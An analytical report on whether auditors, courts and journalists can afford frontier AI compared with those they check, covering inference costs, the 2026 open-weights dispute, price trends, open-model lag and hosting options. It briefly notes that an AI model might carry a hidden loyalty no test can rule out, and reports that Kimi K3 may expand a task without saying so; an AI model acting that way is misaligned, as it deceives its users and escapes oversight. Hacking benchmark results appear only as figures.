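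A checker can more easily be selective about what to examine when one proven case is enough. A journalist needs one solid story about the private force, and a court only has to rule on the case in front of it. The selection also has to be hard to predict, because a minister who knows which suppliers the auditors watch will use different ones. Random checks can deter people even when they rarely catch anyone. An official who would go to prison for signing a false contract may not take an 8% risk.

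The checker has to cover everything when a single miss could be ruinous. Someone defending a court's computer network has to guard every way in, while an intruder needs only one. If there are 1,000 possible ways in and both sides have equal compute, the intruder can spend 1,000 times as much on one of them as the defender can, a lead of 3b. Ord's point about concentrating on a few tasks favours the aggressor here. An inspector who has to certify that a model has no secret loyalty has a similar problem, since one example would prove the loyalty exists but no single test can rule it out.

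### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026 there were reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies answered with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding it. Fortune (2026) counted 25 initial signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. Microsoft said that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August.

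The signatories argue that a few closed models would be single points of failure and leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers. They also argue that people who defend computer systems need models comparable to the ones attackers use. But if Ord is right, defenders with comparable models will get comparable results only when they can also afford to run them for as long as attackers do. The signatories ask policymakers to expand access to compute for startups and researchers, but they don't mention auditors, courts or newspapers, or suggest how much compute to provide or who would pay for it.

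Three days later Anthropic published Amodei's reply, *Our position on open-weights models*. Amodei denied ever having advocated a ban and agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, he wrote, while a defence would take years. Much of what he wrote about compute concerned keeping advanced chips away from China. He mentioned the cost of running open models only in passing, saying that those without dangerous capabilities cost nothing "besides the compute needed to run them".

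In a post on X on 15 August, replying to the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei wrote that AI tends to concentrate power because of its scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more resources. He thought open weights help somewhat but are "nowhere near a sufficient solution", because they shift power towards whoever has the most compute and chips, which he took to be roughly the frontier labs, plus perhaps the hardware companies. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, summarised the point more mildly, writing that open models only partly address concentration because they still need compute to train and run. Amodei's argument is broader than Ord's, which is mainly about the cost of running a model that already exists.

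David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, replied that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize". As Kahn reports, he also warned that a regulator would make models queue for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage against China. These are objections to restricting models, and they don't address unequal compute. Even if a government left every model open to everyone, a ministry with a thousand times the audit office's compute would still get more out of them.

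Christian Catalini, a research scientist at MIT's business school, gave a better answer to Amodei. He agrees that when models are free, the scarce resources become chips and data centres. But he argues that hardware is less winner-take-all than software, because shortages are visible and high prices attract investors who build more. He accepts that this takes time and that power may become more concentrated in the short run. That is a serious concession for those who check power, because a power grab could be over before the new data centres open.

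Amodei would rather rely on institutions. He compares them to the court system, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protects vulnerable people better than mob justice does. If a court ordered the ministry to say which contracts involve drones, and the ministry obeyed, that might help the auditors more than a hundredfold increase in their budget would.

Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, so all three gain if models become cheap and customers spend the savings on running them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), accuses the signatories of having this financial interest, and mocks Microsoft and Nvidia for praising openness while keeping their main products closed.

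Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, was valued at $965 billion in May as it headed for a stock market listing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Closed developers earn back much of the cost of a model in the few months before competitors catch up, according to a commentary that Willison quoted in June, so the quick arrival of cheap open models cuts into their income. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google still signed the letter afterwards, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that they lost nothing by signing.

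### If the extra inference goes into training

Ord's conclusions about open weights assume that developers mostly scale up inference at deployment, when customers use the model. He also considers that they might use it during training. A developer could let a model reason at great length, train a new model to give the same answers without the long reasoning (a step called distillation), and repeat the process with the new model.

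DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go, starting with a network that suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search program ran the network thousands of times to look ahead, which made its play much stronger but much slower. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search would choose, then ran the search with the improved network, and repeated this cycle over 29 million games.

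At the end of training, the system had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The best human players are in the low 3,000s. Distillation had therefore enabled the network to play like a professional with hardly any inference, but search still added more than 2,000 points. A checker who had only the network could advise a human player very well, but would lose practically every game to an opponent who also had the compute to run the search.

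If language models develop like this, several of Ord's conclusions fail or reverse:

| Ord's conclusion | If the extra inference comes at deployment | If it goes into training and developers distil the result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights matter less to a thief | Holds | Reverses, because the weights now contain the expensive improvement |
| Open weights lose value and risk | Holds | Reverses, if someone releases the distilled model |
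| Fewer copies can run at once | Holds | Fails, because each copy is cheap again |
| Richer users get better answers | Holds | Weakens, but survives if the new model also improves with longer runs |
| A small actor can concentrate on a few tasks | Holds | Weakens for the same reason |
| Work can spread over many sites | Holds | Unclear, since training still favours a single site |

Ord expects a mixture of the two. In October 2025 he cited reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on the output of many runs of o1, but he had not seen any company succeed with the full repeated process for language models. AISI's 2026 results also look like a mixture, since newer models solve more tasks and benefit from larger inference budgets.

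Inference during training creates a different problem for those who check a company's power, because the company can use it to build a much stronger model without telling anyone. Ord points out that the European Union's AI Act counts this inference as training compute, but requires oversight only once the company puts the model on the European market.

Other companies can also distil a model once they can query it. Amodei writes that distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, though he doesn't think it lets them overtake. He wants the government to crack down on companies that distil on an industrial scale. The signatories of the open letter defend distillation as a normal technique and want narrow laws against misuse. An audit office that relies on open models has a reason to side with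 the signatories, since a crackdown could make it wait longer for abilities the ministry already has. But distillation would also help an authoritarian government that wants AI for surveillance and repression, which is Amodei's main reason for wanting a crackdown.

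## How fast does the price of a given level of ability fall, and why?

The cost of having AI do a given piece of work has probably been falling by a factor of five to thirteen a year, although published estimates range from less than two to 900. Most of the fall comes from new models that do the same work with less computation, and a small part from cheaper chips. There are signs that list prices stopped falling in early 2026. Meanwhile, the best models have become more expensive to use.

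### How to measure the price of an ability

Raw prices understate how fast the price of a given level of ability falls, because models keep improving. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) puts the fall in the price of input tokens, the text a model reads, at about 60-fold between OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and its GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026, or about twofold a year. Luna is a far better model, so the price of what GPT-3 could do has fallen much further.

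To hold ability fixed, researchers usually choose a benchmark score, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fit a trend to those prices. In March 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, did this with six benchmarks. One of its thresholds was the 33% that GPT-4 scored on GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions. These models set a new low price for that score:

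| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

If a price falls from P₀ to P₁ in t years, the yearly factor is

(P₀ / P₁)^(1/t)

Here the price fell 312-fold in 1.75 years, or about 27-fold a year. Epoch AI reports 40-fold a year because it fitted a line through all six points instead of joining the first to the last. The fitted line starts above the first price, at $53, and ends below the last, at 8 cents.

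Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and threshold. The highest figure appears to come from the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same science questions. GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024, and by December Phi 4 could match it for 12 cents. The price therefore fell about 62-fold in seven months, and the 900-fold figure is roughly that pace extended to a full year. The trend rests on just four models, and Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were the most recent and might not last.

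### Price per token and cost per task

Those figures are prices per token, but an auditor pays for a finished job:

cost of a task = price per token × tokens used

The price per token can rise while the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Since token use fell almost ninefold, each token must have cost about three times as much as before.

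The opposite happens when a new model is cheaper per token but reasons for much longer. Many reasoning models let users choose how much effort to use, and a poor choice can make this worse. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that, on tasks a model could solve at every setting, higher effort used far more tokens with no extra success. With reasoning turned off, however, the agents took more steps to finish. If the audit office used the highest setting for every contract, it could lose much of what falling prices had saved it.

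### Why the estimates disagree

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT (2026) combined old price lists with records of how many tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. Among models that offered the best score for their cost, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on competition mathematics and 4.7-fold on a software benchmark. They summarise this as five- to tenfold a year. The 90% intervals are wide. The one for science runs from 2.4 to 11.5, and the one for software runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost of software work may not have fallen at all.

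They give three reasons why their figures are lower than Epoch AI's. Counting tokens removes the apparent savings from models that are cheap per token but use many tokens. Their price data start in April 2024 and so miss any unusually steep falls when the technology was new. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch AI.

The rate also depends on the level of ability. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The price seems to fall fastest soon after a level of ability first appears, when the only model that has it is often large and inefficient.

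Ruiloba Portilla shows how much one such model can distort an estimate. He calculated the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score, and found that the median fall across different score thresholds was 73-fold a year. When he gave more weight to the thresholds with the most precise trends, the average rose to about 32,000-fold. The increase was due to o1, the first reasoning model, which was expensive per token and used a great many tokens. Any trend that starts with o1 therefore starts from a very high price. Without the threshold that o1 distorted most, the weighted average is 27-fold.

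By February 2026 Epoch AI had lost some confidence in its 2025 analysis, which it said "isn't ideal evidence" because the analysis ignored reasoning models and was probably unusually exposed to contamination, where test questions leak into a model's training data. Its revised estimate was that the price falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In September it published a new study with a headline figure of 13-fold a year. The new study tracks the cost of completing tasks since 2023 and allows for different models, reasoning settings and token budgets, so it matches what a checker buys better than the 2025 analysis does.

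The lowest recent estimate comes from Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models and found that the price per token at constant quality fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. That is a factor of only 1.7. Instead of following the cheapest model at one score, Zhu gave each model a single ability score drawn from many benchmarks and fitted an equation of this form:

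log(price) = constant + b · ability + effect of the month

When two equally able models are sold in different months, any difference in their predicted prices comes from the effect of the month. The change in that effect is therefore the change in price at constant ability. Economists call this a hedonic index and have long used the method for computers.

The average price of all models on sale will fall more slowly than the lowest price for a given level of ability. Zhu's index also gives unused models the same weight as popular ones. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, a similar index fell about sevenfold a year, and about 21-fold when Zhu weighted the models by how many tokens people bought. That is much closer to the other estimates. But the choice of method can't explain the whole gap, because even the lowest price per token among models of above-median ability fell only 37% a year.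 The later period and the use of prices per token instead of per task probably explain some of the rest.

Contamination may be inflating all of these figures, because a cheap model that scores well partly from having seen the questions in training hasn't really matched the expensive one. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could check showed signs of it. Leaving them out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price from 40% to 29%, and the new interval included zero. The ministry's contracts aren't in any model's training data, so the price of examining them may be falling more slowly than the price of passing tests.

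### What makes the price fall

Gundlach and colleagues separate the effects of competition, better hardware and better algorithms. Rival hosts can all sell access to the same open-weight model, which should push its price close to the cost of running it. The price trend for open models therefore mostly reflects technical progress. If prices fall faster when closed models are included, the difference is probably due to competition reducing developers' profit margins. To isolate the effect of algorithms, they divided the trend for open models by the improvement in hardware, which they took to be a 30% fall in cost each year.

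The table gives the yearly factor for each cause. The competition row is the trend for all models divided by the trend for open ones. Multiplying the first three rows gives the last one, apart from rounding.

| Cause | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| All three | 5.3 | 11.7 |

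The algorithmic figure of about three matters most for the future, since competition can only cut prices until profit margins are gone, but it is shaky. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that it covers only two benchmarks and comes from a "sliver" of open models over a short time. The data for open models include 35 price points on the science questions and 30 on the mathematics, all from about a year and a half. The method also assumes that hosts charge close to cost, and some may charge more for faster answers.

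*Efficiency vs Capability* therefore gives this figure only half the weight in its own estimate and divides the rest among three studies of training. Two found that the compute needed to train a model to a given performance fell 2.5- to 2.7-fold a year. The third counted only improvements that help models of every size and found almost no progress, about 1.1-fold a year. The combined estimate is 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 7.5. So the criticism lowers the central figure only slightly, but the fall could be much slower.

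In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues divided algorithmic improvements into those that use fewer parameters for each token and those that make each parameter cheaper to run.

Developers can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer. For any amount of training compute, one model size gives the best performance, and a model below that size needs more training text to compensate. Ruiloba Portilla found that, relative to this best size, models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months. Distillation from a larger model also helps developers use fewer parameters. Another method is to build the model from many parts, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b does.

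Providers make each parameter cheaper to run by storing intermediate results instead of recomputing them, or by having a small model draft several tokens that the large model then checks together. Developers also train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to Epoch AI. The FrontierMath example suggests that concise reasoning can matter more than the price of a token.

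Developers achieve part of the saving on inference by shifting the cost to extra training. This is one reason prices have fallen faster than algorithms have improved.

Shrinking a model also has limits. Epoch AI expects that below some size a model can't have strong general abilities as an agent, however well its developer distils it, and notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle. Ruiloba Portilla cites research on small models that never learned the rare and complex tasks in their training data because the common ones had used up their capacity. This is worrying for auditors because a cheap model might match an expensive one on every standard test and still miss a rare case, such as a private force hidden in a traffic budget.

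### Did the fall slow down in 2026?

List prices per token, adjusted for ability, probably stopped falling in the first half of 2026. Zhu's index rose about 5% between January and July, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. If prices had kept falling at 40% a year, they would have dropped about 26% in those months, which is outside the interval.

But the index falls in steps. Half of its decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Several months without a similar release will make the decline appear to stall, even if nothing fundamental has changed. Adding August 2026 steepens the overall fall again, to about 52% a year, though Zhu doesn't trust that month because its prices came from a different source.

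Large customers may also have received discounts that don't show up in list prices. And a model that needs fewer tokens can make a task cheaper at the same price per token. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but couldn't establish that it had fallen. That result is weak, because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate. Epoch AI's figure describes the whole period since 2023, so a few flat months at the end could easily go unnoticed.

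An overview in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, updated in November 2026, says demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year. While customers compete for chips, the companies that rent them out have little reason to cut prices. But supply was also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw compute. The agent measure includes memory and the links between chips, so hardware may be getting better at inference faster than a count of operations would show.

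A slowdown wouldn't be surprising. In their earlier analysis of prices from mid-2025, Gundlach and colleagues thought the overall price decline was already slowing towards the more modest rate for open models. One would expect this if competition had removed most of the excess profit.

### How long a hundredfold price cut takes

If the price falls by a factor of k each year, it falls by a factor of F after

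log(F) / log(k) years

With $2 million a year, the audit office can spend $50 on each contract, compared with the ministry's $5,000. Prices would have to fall a hundredfold for the office to give every contract the examination that the ministry can afford today. With its original budget of $200,000, the office can spend only $5 per contract, so prices would have to fall a thousandfold.

| Yearly fall | Where the figure comes from | Years to a hundredfold cut | Years to a thousandfold cut |
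|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Zhu, list prices from 2025 to mid-2026 | 9.0 | 13.5 |
| 5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 13-fold | Epoch AI, September 2026 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 50-fold | Epoch AI, median of the 2025 estimates | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Ruiloba Portilla cites the 2025 median, which is probably too optimistic to plan with, given Epoch AI's own doubts about the study. Two to three years is a more reasonable guess for a hundredfold price cut, plus any time when prices don't fall. Even on the optimistic figures, the wait is long compared with the time a minister might need to put a private force in place.

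The office also has to keep switching models to get most of the savings. Zhu found that the list price of a model already on sale fell only about 7% a year, and the rest of the decline came from better models entering the market at similar prices. At 7% a year, a hundredfold cut would take more than 60 years. A company can switch to a new model in an afternoon, but a court or an audit office may first have to test it, approve it and defend its use to the people it investigates. If that takes 18 months, the office is always paying close to the original price for an outdated model.

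### The best results cost more each year

The best available performance is getting more expensive, even as the price of a fixed level of ability falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on each of their three benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year.

The cost of setting a new record can rise even as the price of inference falls. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle running a high-effort version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

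Suppose the best examination of a contract costs $5,000 today. If the price of a given level of ability falls by 90% every year, an examination of the same quality will cost $50 in two years. If the cost of the best performance triples every year, the best examination will by then cost $45,000. An office that needs only today's quality will easily afford it, but one that has to match the best available will need nine times its present budget.

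The range of 3-fold to 18-fold is a rough guide, because it comes from seven record-holding models on the science questions and five on each of the other benchmarks. Spending mattered most on the science questions, where about half of the progress among the best-value models was associated with higher spending, and models under a fixed cost limit had stopped improving much. It mattered far less on mathematics and software. On the mathematics benchmark, a model that cost 10 cents to run did about as well as one from about three months earlier that cost a dollar.

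New frontier models don't always cost more to use. Breaking into AISI's Zero Energy network cost less than half as much with GPT-6.2 Astra as with the slightly older GPT-6 Astra. The highest prices may also apply only briefly. In August 2026, *From BERT to Frontier Agents* reported that budget models matched the flagship from one quarter earlier on most benchmarks of professional work and agentic tasks.

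## How long does a checker wait for frontier ability, and can it run it?

In the two best-documented cases, two to four months passed between a developer's announcement of a model and a release that anyone could buy. A checker that relies on open weights waits about four to eight months longer, and possibly more for unfamiliar work. An audit office could run even the largest open model, but owning the hardware would usually cost far more than paying a host by the token. A larger budget would not help the office if a developer or a government refused it access to a model.

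### From an unreleased model to a public one

A company decides when to reveal that a model exists, so outsiders can only measure the first part of the wait from the announcement. According to a model table from Epoch AI, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it about four months later, in April 2025.

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, and let only selected organisations use it. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, as Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). The public waited about two months and still didn't get everything the selected organisations had, because Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

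Developers of open models can hold them back too. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October Epoch AI was listing it as an open-weight model.

### From a closed model to an open one

To measure this lag, evaluators usually take a new open model, find the first closed model that did equally well on the same tests, and count the months between the two releases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this for GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so the lag was six months. On hacking, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026,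 so the lag was four months.

The table compares this with other estimates from 2026, including ones from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Source and date | What the estimate covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, spring | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| Epoch AI, May | General ability, average since January | 4 |
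| CAISI, July | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, July | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| UK AISI, July | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

It's hard to tell whether open models' lag is growing or shrinking. UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025, so by its tests open models have caught up a little. But Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

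On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty. The interval around Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148 to 159, and its upper end is above the central estimate for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same week.

Open models tend to look better on tests that their developers could have seen. On PortBench, a private software test written by CAISI, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, a gap of 36 points. On SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, the gap was only six points. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models lagging by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The ministry's contracts are more like a private test, so the auditors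 should probably plan for the longer wait.

Developers' own comparisons also need caution. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. But on Epoch AI's wider set of hacking tests, the same model was more than half a year behind.

A lag of a few months can also matter a great deal. The best score on Epoch AI's furniture test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If the rise was steady, a seven-month lag would mean a gap of about 36 percentage points.

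### What Kimi K3 could do

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. In its announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. On work similar to an auditor's, though, it was very close. These scores come from Moonshot AI's model card, which takes some of them from outside evaluators:

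| Benchmark | Kind of work | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA Pro | Questions about a large archive of page images | 63.3 | 69.9 | 63.2 |
| CorpFin v2 | Corporate finance documents | 71.6 | 71.8 | 64.4 |
| Finance Agent v2 | Financial research | 54.4 | 56.3 | 53.8 |
| Legal Research Bench | Legal research | 44.2 | 49.5 | 48.1 |

Fable 5 had been on general sale for five weeks when K3 appeared. If the auditors cared only about tests like these, they might conclude that open models were weeks behind.

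K3 was much weaker at hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models. It still completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes also tested K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. K3 never used one to take full control of the target, while the strongest models did so with about 20.

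In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind overall, with six as his median guess. He thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in practice. He also noted that Moonshot ran all its tests at maximum effort, which typically uses many more tokens than similar tests of Fable or Sol.

Some of K3's other weaknesses would matter in an audit. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, measured its hallucination rate at 51%, up from 39% for its predecessor. The rate is a measure of how often a model invents an answer. Moonshot also warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous. An auditor who asks it to look for irregular payments would have to check that it hadn't expanded the task without saying so.

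### Does it really need 64 chips?

Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more connected AI chips for efficiency, but this isn't the minimum. The minimum depends mostly on memory. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, but it may need any of the others for the next one, so all 2.8 trillion have to stay loaded. Moonshot stores most of them in four bits, or half a byte, each, which comes to about 1.4 terabytes, though the actual files take up 1.56 terabytes. The chips also need working memory for each user's text.

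One server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to run Kimi K3. The guide *Kimi K3*, from the makers of SGLang, a free program for running models, includes a tested set-up for such a server and less thoroughly tested ones for 16 H200 chips or 32 of the older H100s. SGLang's makers had measured the single server's speed on the final weights but hadn't rechecked its accuracy.

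The larger number makes sense for a company with many customers. K3 has 896 experts and sends each token to 16 of them. If the experts are spread over 64 chips and thousands of requests arrive together, every chip is in use, whereas with a few requests on a few chips, much of the hardware is idle.

The cloud company Lambda ran K3 on 16 B200 chips with 32 requests at a time and processed 1,492 input and output tokens a second, or about 93 per chip. The SGLang project mentions a 64-chip test that reached about 3,000 per chip. The workloads may not be comparable, but even a much smaller difference would put a small organisation with its own server at a big disadvantage.

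### Buying tokens, renting chips or owning a server

Suppose the auditors want K3 to read all 40,000 contracts once, at 10,000 tokens each, and write 2,500 tokens about each one. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. The reading costs $1,200 and the writing $1,500, for a total of $2,700, or just over 1% of the office's $200,000 yearly AI budget. The office wouldn't have to send the files to Moonshot, since other companies host the model too, including SiliconFlow, which charges the same prices.

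At the speed Lambda measured, 16 rented chips would take almost four days to do the same job. In one hour they process tokens that Moonshot would sell for $29, so renting saves money only if each chip costs less than $1.81 an hour.

The table is based on illustrative assumptions of $4 per chip-hour in rent and $500,000 for an eight-chip server that lasts four years. Neither figure includes electricity or staff.

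| Option | Cost to the audit office |
|---|---|
| Buy tokens from a host | $2,700 per reading of the archive |
| Rent 16 chips | About $6,000 per reading |
| Own a server | $125,000 a year, however little the office uses it |

On these assumptions, the office would have to run the whole archive through a model 46 times a year before owning a server became cheaper than buying tokens. A server as fast as Lambda's 16 chips would take about half the year to do this. Few audit offices have that much work for a model, so the main reason to own a server is secrecy. If the law forbids the auditors to send the contracts to any outside company, keeping the work in-house costs them about $122,000 a year extra.

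An open model isn't always the cheap choice, either. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot didn't price K3 as a discount substitute. Artificial Analysis put K3's average cost at 94 cents per benchmark task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A checker that can accept an older level of ability saves much more. UK AISI compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model that came out five months later, cost 28 cents.

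Smaller models can also run on hardware that a local newspaper could own. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. It said the real lag might be longer, because developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks. That estimate is now old, and the best open models have grown further beyond the capacity of such cards. DeepSeek R1, a leading open model in early 2025, had 671 billion parameters. K3 has more than four times as many, and just holding its weights would take 49 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each.

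### How followers catch up

Open models come mostly from companies with much less compute than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two of its Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho considers three explanations for how such companies can be only months behind.

Followers might find better methods of their own. Moonshot says that changes to K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning compute into ability. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) suggests that the simplest explanation for how such a small model could match leading American ones is that Z.ai has become very good at building models, having worked on the series since 2021. But Ho doubts that followers generally innovate faster than leaders. Testing new ideas takes compute, and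 the richer companies also pay for the best researchers.

Followers can also copy methods by reading published papers or hiring people who know them. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months, some with a fraction of the training compute. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need about three months for a training run, in Ho's example, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime. Leaders can also copy followers, which is especially easy when the followers publish their weights.

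Ho thinks distillation helps followers most. It doesn't take much data. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek R1 using about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its use of Claude. Ho weakly guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. If it cut compute fourfold, a tenfold compute disadvantage would shrink to 2.5-fold.

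Distilled models also lose abilities unevenly as they get smaller. DeepSeek R1 scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 72% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. A distilled version with 1.5 billion parameters still scored 84% on the mathematics but only 34% on the science.

Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder saw K3's poor hacking results as support for the accusation. Distillation could explain those results, because a public model that refuses hacking requests, or hands them to a weaker model, gives a distiller few good examples to learn from. The evidence is only indirect, since Moonshot may not have trained K3 for hacking. But if distillation is the explanation, open models will be slowest to acquire the abilities that developers withhold from the public.

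### What could lengthen the wait

US export controls have made it hard for Chinese companies to buy advanced chips, but they could still rent them in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

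A longer gap between releases lengthens the lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose a new open model is L months behind when it comes out, and the next one follows G months later. The lag grows from L to L + G while users wait, so on average it is

L + G/2

With L and G both at six months, the average lag is nine months and the worst is twelve. If G doubles to twelve months, the average rises to twelve and the worst to eighteen. A checker can avoid some of this lag by switching to another company's model, but the rule also affects Z.ai and DeepSeek.

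Companies may also stop publishing their weights, and the lag in the table depends on someone with a nearly leading model being willing to publish. Ho points out that Alibaba has shown signs of preferring closed releases, and that Meta, which once championed open models, has wavered. In April 2026 Ho thought it unlikely that Chinese companies would narrow the gap much within two or three years, though smuggled chips, rented chips or progress in China's own chip industry could help them.

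A crackdown on distillation would also slow followers. In *Cut Off*, an essay on access to frontier AI, Leicht expects developers to demand more proof of identity and to restrict what ordinary customers can do. Honest customers would have to go through the same checks. A journalist might not want to explain to an AI company why she needs its best model, particularly if she is investigating that company.

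### When a checker can't buy access

Mythos Preview is the clearest case of restricted access. Anthropic offered it through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that selected organisations could find and fix flaws in their software before others could exploit them. Leicht writes that cybersecurity start-ups and allied governments found only a limited selection of US-based corporations on the list of partners. OpenAI then limited the release of a similar model, GPT-5.5-cyber, and even a much larger budget would not have got an audit office access to either model.

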